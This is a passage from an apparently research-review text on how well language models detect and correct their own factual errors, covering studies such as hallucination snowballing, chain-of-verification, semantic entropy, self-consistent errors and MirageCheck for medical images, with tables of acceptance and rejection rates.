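The paper also uses a combined measure that penalizes irrelevant snippets, on which FIDES beat RARR by 17 to 22 points. Searching with the whole answer also beat RARR on WebQSP and StrategyQA, because most of the snippets it found supported some part of the answer, even though they left many facts uncovered.

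In another test, the researchers replaced the facts with generated questions and left the rest of FIDES unchanged. Final attribution fell by 8 to 19 points, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that searching with facts retrieves more supporting text than searching with questions. It is much weaker evidence that searching with facts helps a system find errors, because a search for a claim can favor pages that repeat it, and the attribution score doesn't count snippets that contradict the answer.

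The paper suggests that editing sometimes left the scores unchanged or lowered them because the comparison may have missed small errors or the editor may have introduced new ones. The comparison could not be tested separately because there were no labeled examples. The paper also reports "abnormal editing" rates of 43.75% for GPT-3.5, 35% for both Gemini and Llama 2, and 20% for Llama 3. It does not define the term exactly, but one table applies it to setups in which a score fell after editing, so the rates are probably shares of setups rather than of individual edits.

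### Chained and independent search questions

Search questions can also carry errors forward when each one depends on earlier answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FaVe*, compared such chains with questions answered independently. Their system writes the questions first and builds the answer from the results, so the questions determine what the answer covers. Because there is no draft to repair, the experiments bear on the search and answering steps of a repair system but don't test editing.

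In one example of chained searches, a user asks how devices measure their remaining battery charge. The model searches for how to measure battery life and finds a page describing a nanowire battery that holds ten times the charge of existing ones. It wrongly concludes that nanowires measure battery life, so it goes off topic and searches for how nanowires work.

Kim and colleagues instead had the model write all its questions before answering any. The model then answered each question from the documents retrieved for it, without seeing the other answers. The full FaVe method also generated eight sets of questions and chose the best set using the model's judgment of the questions' relevance and the search engine's score for the top document.

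The experiments tested the methods with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions that need long explanations. Claim recall is the share of claims in a human-written reference that also appear in the model's answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that its cited documents support.

| Method | Claim recall | Citation recall | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 10.4% | 45.4% | 8.9 seconds |
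| Chained questions | 11.3% | 45.8% | 21.9 seconds |
| Independent answers | 12.8% | 52.1% | 8.1 seconds |
| Full FaVe method | 15.3% | 55.8% | 9.1 seconds |

Kim and colleagues then restored each part of the chain separately. Claim recall fell back to about the level of a single search when earlier answers could influence later questions, and citation recall eventually fell below the single-search level when earlier answers could influence later ones. The second result supports the reasoning behind factored answering, which is that text a model has already written can interfere with its later answers even when documents are available.

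The search engine's score predicted whether the documents would support the answer. The model's judgment of its own questions did not predict this, but it helped predict claim recall when the search score was also high, so both signals were useful for choosing questions.

Chaining questions can still help when one question depends on the answer to another. On StrategyQA's multi-step questions, the plain chain found the required fact at the first step less than 18% of the time. When Kim and colleagues checked the question at each step before continuing, the chained method reached a claim recall of 20.8%, compared with 18.3% for FaVe, but took about three times as long.

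### What different retrievers change

In *Mask-to-Correct+*, Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) corrected the same claims using five retrievers, which are programs that select passages for a query. Their method hides parts of a claim that may be wrong, has a model fill the gaps using retrieved text, and chooses among the corrections. Another version takes a vote across the corrections from several retrievers. All the tests used single claims, which are easier to search for and edit than long answers.

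The scores below measure how closely the edits match a reference correction, based on the words the system added, kept and deleted. FEVER contains general claims and SciFact scientific ones. The model was Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Source of evidence | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 46.0 | 35.7 |
| RM3, which adds related words to the query | 46.5 | 39.2 |
| ColBERT, which compares meanings word by word | 48.4 | 37.7 |
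| Contriever, which compares whole passages by meaning | 49.3 | 37.1 |
| MonoT5, which reorders BM25's results | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| Vote across all except RM3 | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Evidence chosen by annotators | 51.3 | 42.6 |

Changing the retriever moved the score by about four points on FEVER and six on SciFact. The SciFact test had only 100 claims, so small differences mean little. Evidence chosen by annotators gave scores only about one point above MonoT5's. Better search would therefore add little to this system. The remaining failures lie mainly in comparison and editing, or in the measure, which can penalize a correct edit for different wording.

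One false claim was that the song "One Dance" is by a Mexican; it is by the Canadian rapper Drake. BM25 returned a page about the Mexican Hat Dance, probably because the claim's error put the word "Mexican" in the query. Contriever found a page about an American ballet company, while ColBERT and MonoT5 found Drake's song. RM3 found a Canadian film with the same title, which could lead an editor to the right nationality from a page about the wrong work.

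Voting helped slightly on FEVER, where different retrievers can make different mistakes, but on SciFact it did worse than MonoT5 alone. Santra and colleagues suggest that the votes of several weak retrievers outweighed that of the best one. In one FEVER example, a claim gave the number of Mormons as 417. One candidate correction had the reference figure of 15,882,417, but voting selected 64,123. Voting also raised the total processing time on FEVER from about 10 hours to 38.

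A system can have good evidence and still fail to correct a claim. One claim said that *The Giver* was a TV show, and the system had a correct candidate calling it a film. The candidate scored only slightly higher than the original claim on evidence, at 0.997 against 0.975, but much lower on wording, at 0.767 against 1.0. The reward for preserving the original wording outweighed the small difference in evidence, so the system kept the error. The evidence score should have separated the two claims more clearly.

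In another case, the original claim was that LinkedIn is based in Spain, and the system changed it to say that LinkedIn is not based in Spain. The correction is true, but it leaves out that the company is based in the United States.

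## Tests of whether a model recognises its own wrong answers

Models often judge their own wrong answers to be correct. In a 2026 test, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its correct trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Deleting the answers it rejected would make the rest somewhat more accurate. On reasoning problems, models reject many more of their correct answers, and repeated checking can do more harm than good.

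In all these tests the checker sees the answer or claim it is judging, which factored answering would hide.

### False claims that support a wrong answer

An earlier test found much better error detection. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that the models often got wrong. When a model supported its wrong answer with a false claim, they asked the same model about that claim in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of these claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

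Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to stay consistent with it, including claims it would otherwise reject. They built three sets of 500 questions to provoke this:

- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that said no had to invent factors.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? There never was, so a model that said yes had to name someone who didn't fit.
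- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can you get from one city to another? You never could, so a model that said yes had to invent a connection.

These questions take several steps to work out, but both models started more than 95% of their answers with yes or no. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of those on the other two sets. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it would reject if asked about it separately.

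The detection rates may not apply to biographies. A model can check a factor by dividing and check a flight by rereading the list, so only the senator questions depended on memory, as a biography does. The claims in a biography also depend less on each other than an answer and its justification do. When Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of a biography false, the next sentence was almost as accurate as before.

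The rates also cover only false claims, and there is no rate for how often a model wrongly rejects true ones. On the prime-number questions, a model that always answered no would have scored 100%.

### Gemma's judgments of its own trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues measured both error rates on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Gemma first gave a short answer and a confidence rating, with no reasoning. The researchers then gave it the question and its answer, and it replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, they gave it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked for the correct answer. GPT-4o graded the first and final answers.

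Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. Its false acceptance rate was 68% and its false rejection rate was 2%. Putting these into the formula for deletion gives

$$p' = \frac{0.755 \times 0.98}{0.755 \times 0.98 + 0.245 \times 0.68} \approx 0.82$$

Out of 100 answers, Gemma would delete about eight wrong ones and one or two right ones, leaving 74 right and 17 wrong. A rejection is therefore strong evidence of an error, but an acceptance only slightly raises the chance that an answer is right.

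The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%. It left more right answers than deletion did (79 out of 100), but also more wrong ones (21). Judging by the published figures, it corrected about 300 wrong answers and made a few dozen right ones wrong.

Some of this gain may not come from checking. The instructions banned reasoning in the first answer but not in the second, which often included it. The experiment had no comparison in which Gemma simply answered again with reasoning allowed. The second answers were also longer and harder to grade. GPT-4o's grades agreed with exact text matching for 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of second ones.

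The first answers were typically one to three tokens long. Checking a biography requires first extracting the claims from its sentences, and many of those claims concern obscure facts, so the 0.82 does not predict results for long answers.

### Wrong answers that Gemma had not produced

For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers of varying plausibility. The prompt now described each answer as "the candidate's" instead of Gemma's own.

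| Wrong answer shown | Gemma accepted it | Gemma then changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | not listed |
| Plausible and close to the right answer | 31% | 75% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 93% |
| From an unrelated subject | 2% | 99% |

Gemma may seem to accept its own wrong answers more readily than GPT-4o's because the rows cover different kinds of question. Gemma's wrong answers all come from questions it had failed, while GPT-4o's also cover the questions Gemma had got right, which were the majority. A model that can answer a question correctly can easily reject a wrong answer to it. The paper's text attributes the tendency to say yes to the difficulty of the judgment, while a figure caption attributes it to the answers being Gemma's own. Testing the second explanation would require comparing the two kinds of wrong answer on questions that Gemma had failed.

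Gemma also accepted a smaller share of its own errors here than in the main test (59% against 68%). Calling the answer "the candidate's" may have helped, or the smaller set of questions may have been easier to judge.

### How early the verdict forms

As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations at each token. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on Gemma's activations at the line break right after the model's answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations could not depend on the later request to verify the answer.

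The probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958, while a combination of Gemma's stated confidence and its word probabilities reached 0.715.

These high scores measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and Gemma often accepts wrong answers. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A system that used this probe to check answers would probably accept many of the same errors.

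The researchers also tested whether Gemma uses this information. When they replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other answers, Gemma could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability. Removing only those activations from an intact prompt had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate an answer as it processes it, before being asked whether the answer is correct.

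### Detecting an error without knowing the answer

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right. Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.524 and 0.531.

A probe trained to predict successful corrections did slightly better, at 0.614. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. That is a strong claim for a probe that ranks a fixable error above an unfixable one 61% of the time. The probes reached 0.81–0.86 on GPT-4o's wrong answers. Gemma could usually answer those questions correctly, and 83–89% of its changes succeeded.

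If two thirds of new answers are wrong, a model that rewrites a rejected claim from memory will usually replace one error with another. In a long draft, deleting the claim is safer unless the system can look the fact up.

### Claims from long answers

Evidence on long answers is less precise. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, studied models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They split long answers into claims and had each model judge its own claims. Later sentences contained more unsupported claims, as in the studies by Min and colleagues and by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues.

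Tu and colleagues use two measures of self-judgment. Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct. Even the advanced models scored below 100%, so they rejected some supported claims. The abstract defines Self-Unknown as the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect, which would make a high score good. But it also describes scores above zero as a sign of uncertainty and links higher scores to less accurate answers. Because these descriptions conflict, Self-Unknown can't safely be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

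They also found that unsupported claims could become more common without a significant change in how the model judged its claims. A checker with constant error rates lets more errors through where the draft contains more of them. With Gemma's rates from the trivia test, for example, deleting the claims it rejects would raise the share of correct claims from 90% to 93% in an opening passage and from 60% to 68% in a later one.

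The figures from Min and colleagues allow a rough estimate of false acceptance. ChatGPT's verdicts put the share of correct claims in its biographies at 90.1%, against the annotators' 58.3%. Even if it accepted every supported claim, it must also have accepted about

$$\frac{90.1 - 58.3}{100 - 58.3} \approx 76\%$$

of the unsupported ones, though some of those may have been true. The figure is close to Gemma's 68%, although the model is older and the task is different.

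### The dispute over self-correction

Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics, common-sense questions and HotpotQA, and found that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve accuracy and could lower it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they disagreed with several earlier papers that had reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them.

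Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* to explain the conflicting results, and found two common flaws in the studies that reported gains. Some studies used the correct answers during correction. For example, the RCI method revised only answers already known to be wrong, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Other studies started with needlessly poor first answers. In some tests of Self-Refine, the prompt for the first answer contained examples that did not match the task, while the correction prompt contained suitable ones.

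After setting these studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work showing that a model could improve its best first answer in general tasks merely by prompting itself for feedback. They identify three conditions under which self-correction does work:

- Checking is much easier than answering, for example because the answer splits into parts that the model can verify one at a time.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, such as from running a program or searching for documents.
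- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

They also conclude that the main difficulty is producing feedback, since models can usually revise an answer well when the feedback is reliable.

The survey classifies chain-of-verification as intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model drafts and corrects an answer without outside information. It treats the method as an exception to the negative results because the model can check each name in a list of politicians separately. This explains why Dhuliawala and colleagues found large gains on lists while Jie Huang and colleagues found none on questions with a single answer.

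This explanation fits the results on biographies less well. A biography also splits into claims, but checking a claim is not always easier than making it. "Where was this politician born?" is easier to answer than a request to list everyone born in Boston, but asking for the year of Ilona Varga's doctorate makes the model recall the same fact it needed for the draft. Splitting the answer still helps in another way, because the model can delete a doubtful claim and keep the rest.

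The comparison in the chain-of-verification paper may not fully meet the survey's standard either, because the unchecked drafts came from prompts with fewer worked examples and may not have been the model's best. The same objection applies to Gemma's second attempt at the trivia questions, because Gemma had no room to reason on its first attempt.

The survey labels RARR "unfair" in a technical sense, because RARR searches the web only to correct a draft, although a system could also search before writing it. Gao and colleagues' experiments can therefore show that the revised text is better than the draft, but not that searching after drafting is better than searching from the start.

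### Repeated checks on reasoning problems

The experiments by Samanta and colleagues also show why repeated self-correction can fail. In their method, the model keeps going back to the first faulty step it finds until it accepts a solution or runs out of attempts. They tried several rules for deciding when to start again. The table shows their results as false acceptance and false rejection rates.

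| Start again if | False acceptance | False rejection | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check fails the solution | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks fails it | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks fail it | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks fail it | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Using nine checks made the system stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule for combining them, but under every rule it spoiled a larger share of right answers than it corrected of wrong ones. The last two columns are shares of different groups, so the overall effect depends on how many first answers were right. With a single check, correction would break even if about 36% of first answers were right, but the actual average was 52%, so correction would lower accuracy overall.

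The longer a solution stayed in the loop, the more damage the loop did and the less likely the model was to recognise a correct solution. When the loop ended because the model accepted its solution, the system had made only 2.5% of right answers wrong and had corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. The share of right answers made wrong was 51.3% when the model rejected a solution but couldn't find a faulty step, and 77.4% when the system ran out of attempts. The safeguard returns the first answer in these last two cases.

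Across the eight models and six tests, the published scores average 52.2% before correction, 51.5% after correction without the safeguard and 53.5% with it. Chain-of-verification averaged 46.3%, so the method had most of its lead before correction began. That lead probably came from writing the first solution one step at a time, which raised the average from 45.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.2%.

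The experiment used the factored variant of chain-of-verification, with two to four questions per problem. Averaged over the eight models, it helped on the tests where first answers were mostly wrong and hurt on those where they were mostly right:

| Test | First answer | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| MATH, hardest problems | 33.1% | 35.4% |
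| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 39.1% | 45.0% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 70.9% | 62.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 78.6% | 75.6% |

Most of the gains on the two competition tests came from three of the larger models. Solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, so a second pass may have helped these models simply by giving them another chance to finish.

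Kamoi and colleagues argue that self-correction should also beat other ways of using the same amount of computation. One is to have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. Samanta and colleagues report that ten votes averaged 48.3% on five of the six tests, compared with 43.0% for chain-of-verification and 40.6% for a single answer. Voting used ten calls and chain-of-verification five to seven, so the amounts of computation were not quite equal. Voting also needs answers that software can match exactly, which makes it harder to use on biographies.

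Samanta and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 20–40 points when the experimenters told the models which solutions were wrong. This supports the survey's view that models can often correct an error once they know it is there. But the gain overstates their ability on multiple-choice tests, where a model can keep guessing until it finds the right option. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, the smallest model rose from 20% to 63%.

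### Self-verification as a confidence signal

The usefulness of a model's verdict depends on the task. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on pairs of statements, asking whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They focused on the "neither" cases because Gemma almost never changed its answer on the others. The table compares these results with those from the trivia test and from the single check used by Samanta and colleagues. The last column shows how much the ratio of right to wrong answers would improve if the system deleted every rejected answer, calculated with the deletion formula.

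| Task | False acceptance | False rejection | Improvement in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Gemma | 68% | 2% | 1.4 times |
| Pairs of statements, Gemma | 34% | 45% | 1.6 times |
| Reasoning, average of eight models | 32% | 33% | 2.1 times |

On trivia, deleting the answers that Gemma judges to be wrong would improve the ratio least but remove almost no right answers. On the pairs of statements, it would improve the ratio slightly more but remove nearly half of the right answers. A designer who tested the check on only one of these tasks could easily misjudge how well it works on the other.

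Verdicts also differ between models. Samanta and colleagues found that models from the same family behaved alike and that larger models did not consistently give better verdicts. On trivia, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as Gemma did.

A confidence score gives a designer more control than a yes-or-no judgment, because the designer can set a stricter threshold for a medical summary than for a quiz. The score is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On trivia questions, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, and its word probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.76. Given one right and one wrong answer, either signal would therefore rank the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time.

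Training can also affect a model's confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) calculated confidence from the probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No" when judging its own answer. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Xie's team found that training on example answers kept these scores in line with accuracy, while training on rewards or on preferences between answers made the models overconfident.

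## Tests of whether the same error returns when the draft is hidden

Hiding the draft keeps a model from copying a false claim or agreeing with it on sight, but the model may still give the same wrong answer from memory. In a 2026 test on medical images, models that answered again without seeing their first answer repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, 79% of the time. No one appears to have measured this rate for claims in long text answers. In tests on short answers, asking again exposes many errors, but models repeat some errors every time, and these make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

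### How fresh answers expose invented details

Invented details tend to vary between fresh answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation to find false claims. They call a claim a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary. Their method does not address a separate category of errors, those that a model repeats because its training data contained them.

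Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then calculates

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of the meaning *c*. If the model's word probabilities are unavailable, *P*(*c*) is the share of sampled answers with that meaning. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing.

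For biographies, the procedure resembles factored answering with many more questions:

1. A model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, avoiding yes/no questions.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times.
4. Software calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, then averages over the six questions.

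Testing the ten claims about Ilona Varga would take 180 fresh answers. Each prompt leaves out the claim being tested but includes the biography before it, so an earlier error can still influence the answer.

For a single question about the year of her doctorate, the entropy would be:

| Three fresh answers | Semantic entropy with the draft's 1931 included |
|---|---|
| 1927, 1929, 1934 | 1.39 |
| 1931, 1927, 1929 | 1.04 |
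| 1927, 1927, 1927 | 0.56 |
| 1931, 1931, 1931 | 0 |

A true claim that the model knows well would also score zero, so the method can't distinguish it from an error that never varies.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little online coverage. They judged 45 of the claims false. Semantic entropy separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better overall than asking GPT-4 the same question after showing it the fresh answers, although that method was slightly better when the system could reject more than a fifth of the claims. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

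Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on short answers from older open models, while the three alternatives scored between 0.69 and 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues infer that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary. Semantic entropy is less useful for a model whose errors are mostly stable.

### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted stable errors directly. They took each model's most probable answer to a question, then sampled 15 more with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). A wrong answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer:

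$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_{15} \equiv r_{\text{first}}$$

A separate model decided whether two answers had the same meaning by testing whether each implied the other.

This definition is strict, because one different answer in 15 puts an error in the inconsistent group. If a model repeated an error 90% of the time, all 15 samples would match only about 21% of the time. The count therefore understates how often a single fresh answer would repeat the draft. But Tan and colleagues asked the same question in the same words each time, whereas a verification question may ask about the fact in a different way.

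Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but asking it again exposes a smaller share of them. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training on example answers.

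GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, shows a similar problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who sampled 50 answers to each question they were assigned. On the science test GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no help in identifying correct answers.

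The participants wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who tried the question. The figure for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was 14% on the same questions. But GPQA is multiple-choice, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. This preference would not affect answers to an open question about a biography.

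### Detecting stable errors

Tan and colleagues then tested whether four kinds of detector could tell wrong answers from right ones. They used the same number of wrong answers for each kind of error and matched them with an equal number of right answers. The table gives AUROC averages calculated from their results for four models on both datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
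|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgment of the answer shown to it | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Two-model probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Two-model probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.94 | 0.86 |

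Semantic entropy had to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their lack of variation. It scored below 0.5 because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The other detectors' lower scores are more informative. Stable errors were harder to separate from correct answers even with a probe that had access to the model's activations.

The two-model probe adds a second language model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. Software trains a probe on each model's activations and combines their scores:

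$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{score from the first model} + \lambda \times \text{score from the second}$$

Tan and colleagues chose the weight λ that worked best on validation data. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, a probe on that model alone scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the score to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama scored 0.874 by itself, so nearly all of its gain came from being a better checker. The smaller Llama also added useful information, even though it scored lower than Qwen by itself.

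A probe needs labeled answers for training and access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models usually don't offer. Most verification systems can use a second model only through its answers or judgments.

### Repeated errors on medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models both when they check their own answer with it visible and when they answer again with the first answer hidden. Its audit, VeriMap, covers six open vision-language models, which take an image and text as input, on five sets of medical questions. The models are small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

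Each model first answered a question about an image. In a new prompt, it then saw the image, the question and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Part of the problem was that a model would agree with whatever answer the prompt proposed, which it can't do when the answer is hidden. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4, one of the six models, had accepted, and replaced each with a conflicting answer to the same question. Phi-4 also accepted the conflicting answer in 187 cases. When the two answers were yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

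#### Own errors and other models' errors

Jin and colleagues tested whether models were especially lenient towards their own errors by having all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had produced. This gave 122,364 judgments of 20,394 answers. The prompt did not reveal which model had written the answer.

A simple comparison of acceptance rates could mislead, because some models accept more answers than others, and some write more plausible errors. The researchers therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates these influences together. In simplified form:

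$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \text{checker} + \text{writer} + \text{dataset} + \beta \times \text{own} + \text{question effects}$$

The variable "own" is 1 if the checker wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and each checker has a separate β. The question effects are random effects, so some questions can produce more false acceptances than others, both in general and for a particular checker. The odds ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which the odds of acceptance change when the checker wrote the answer.

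| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

An odds ratio of 8.53 means that the odds of acceptance, not the probability, are 8.53 times as high. If a checker accepted 50% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that it accepted about 70% of its own, and 8.53 would mean about 90%.

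A model is more likely to miss an error when checking an answer it wrote. One likely cause is that a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include questions it can answer. The random effects probably adjust for only part of this difference. A model might also prefer its own style. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models favored their own answers in both groups, and the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. But the difference was close to zero or negative for three of the six models, so this is weak evidence that the preference is specific to errors.

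#### Answering again without the first answer

When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and asked the question again, the new answer was the same as the old one or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new answers kept the error, 16.0% contained a different or unresolved error, and 8.3% were correct. Some were yes/no questions, where a second wrong answer must match the first. But the correction rate was lower on open questions (7.3%) than on yes/no questions (13.9%).

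In the simple model of factored answering, *s* is about 0.76 to 0.79 here, so even a perfect comparison of the two answers would accept more than three quarters of the errors. In practice, checking by answering again with the draft hidden accepted 89.6% of wrong answers, more than when the models saw the answer. If the 79.0% applies to the same answers, the comparison step missed about half of the real disagreements.

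This result does not necessarily conflict with chain-of-verification, where hiding the draft helped on all four tasks. The hidden check on medical images repeated the original question word for word, whereas chain-of-verification's questions about list entries were different from the original request and easier.

### A narrower question about the image

MirageCheck, the remedy that Jin and colleagues propose, changes the question as well as hiding the answer. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted:

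1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, to produce a rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them.
3. In the Measure step, it sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
4. In the Bind step, it sees the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If it chooses the rival, the system rejects the first answer.

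Suppose that in the first answer a scan shows fluid around the left lung, and in the rival answer the fluid is around the right lung. The Contrast step could produce the question "Which side is the fluid on?" The rival answer is used to identify what needs checking, and does not count as a vote against the first answer.

The table compares four checks, averaged over the models and datasets. The false rejection rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows how deletion changes the ratio of right to wrong answers.

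| Check | False acceptance | False rejection | Improvement in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the visible answer | 72.9% | 16.1% | 1.15 times |
| Answer again with the first answer hidden | 89.6% | 5.2% | 1.06 times |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 58.9% | 25.5% | 1.26 times |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38.0% | 1.57 times |

(The 72.9% comes from a different table in the paper from the 71.0% given above.)

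MirageCheck separated right from wrong answers best, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones. It had no advantage on MedXpert-QA, the dataset where all the checks did little better than chance. The size of the overall gain is uncertain, because the paper's results for individual models imply a false acceptance rate of 44.8% instead of 39.5%.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the gain, Jin and colleagues ran the plain check nine times and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck on the same cases. But they ran the checks at temperature zero, which removes nearly all variation between runs, so the comparison doesn't show how well nine varied checks would do.

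A separate test isolated the effect of hiding the answers in the Measure step. When the model could see both answers while it examined the image, false acceptance rose by 3.0 percentage points. Hiding the answers helped, but much less than the whole procedure did.

Jin and colleagues also fed each verdict back to the model for five rounds of correction. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain check but was 41.3% with MirageCheck, which prevented the decline without producing a real gain.

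### From images to text

The rates from VeriMap probably don't apply to biographies. A model can get an image question wrong because it misread the picture, an error that can't happen when it recalls a date. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the rate varies widely even among image questions. Much larger text models may also know more of the facts they are checking.

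The finding that a fresh prompt can reproduce an error without any copying does carry over, and the text experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Ding found the same thing. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that larger models were no more consistent between short and long answers than smaller ones. They did not record whether two wrong answers to the same question matched, so their results can't provide a value for *s*.

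MirageCheck is harder to transfer to closed-book checks. Its Measure step works because the model can look at the image again, but a model checking the year of Ilona Varga's doctorate from memory has no source to consult. If the draft gives 1931 and a fresh answer gives 1927, the system can prompt the model to choose between them, but only a retrieved document would add new evidence.

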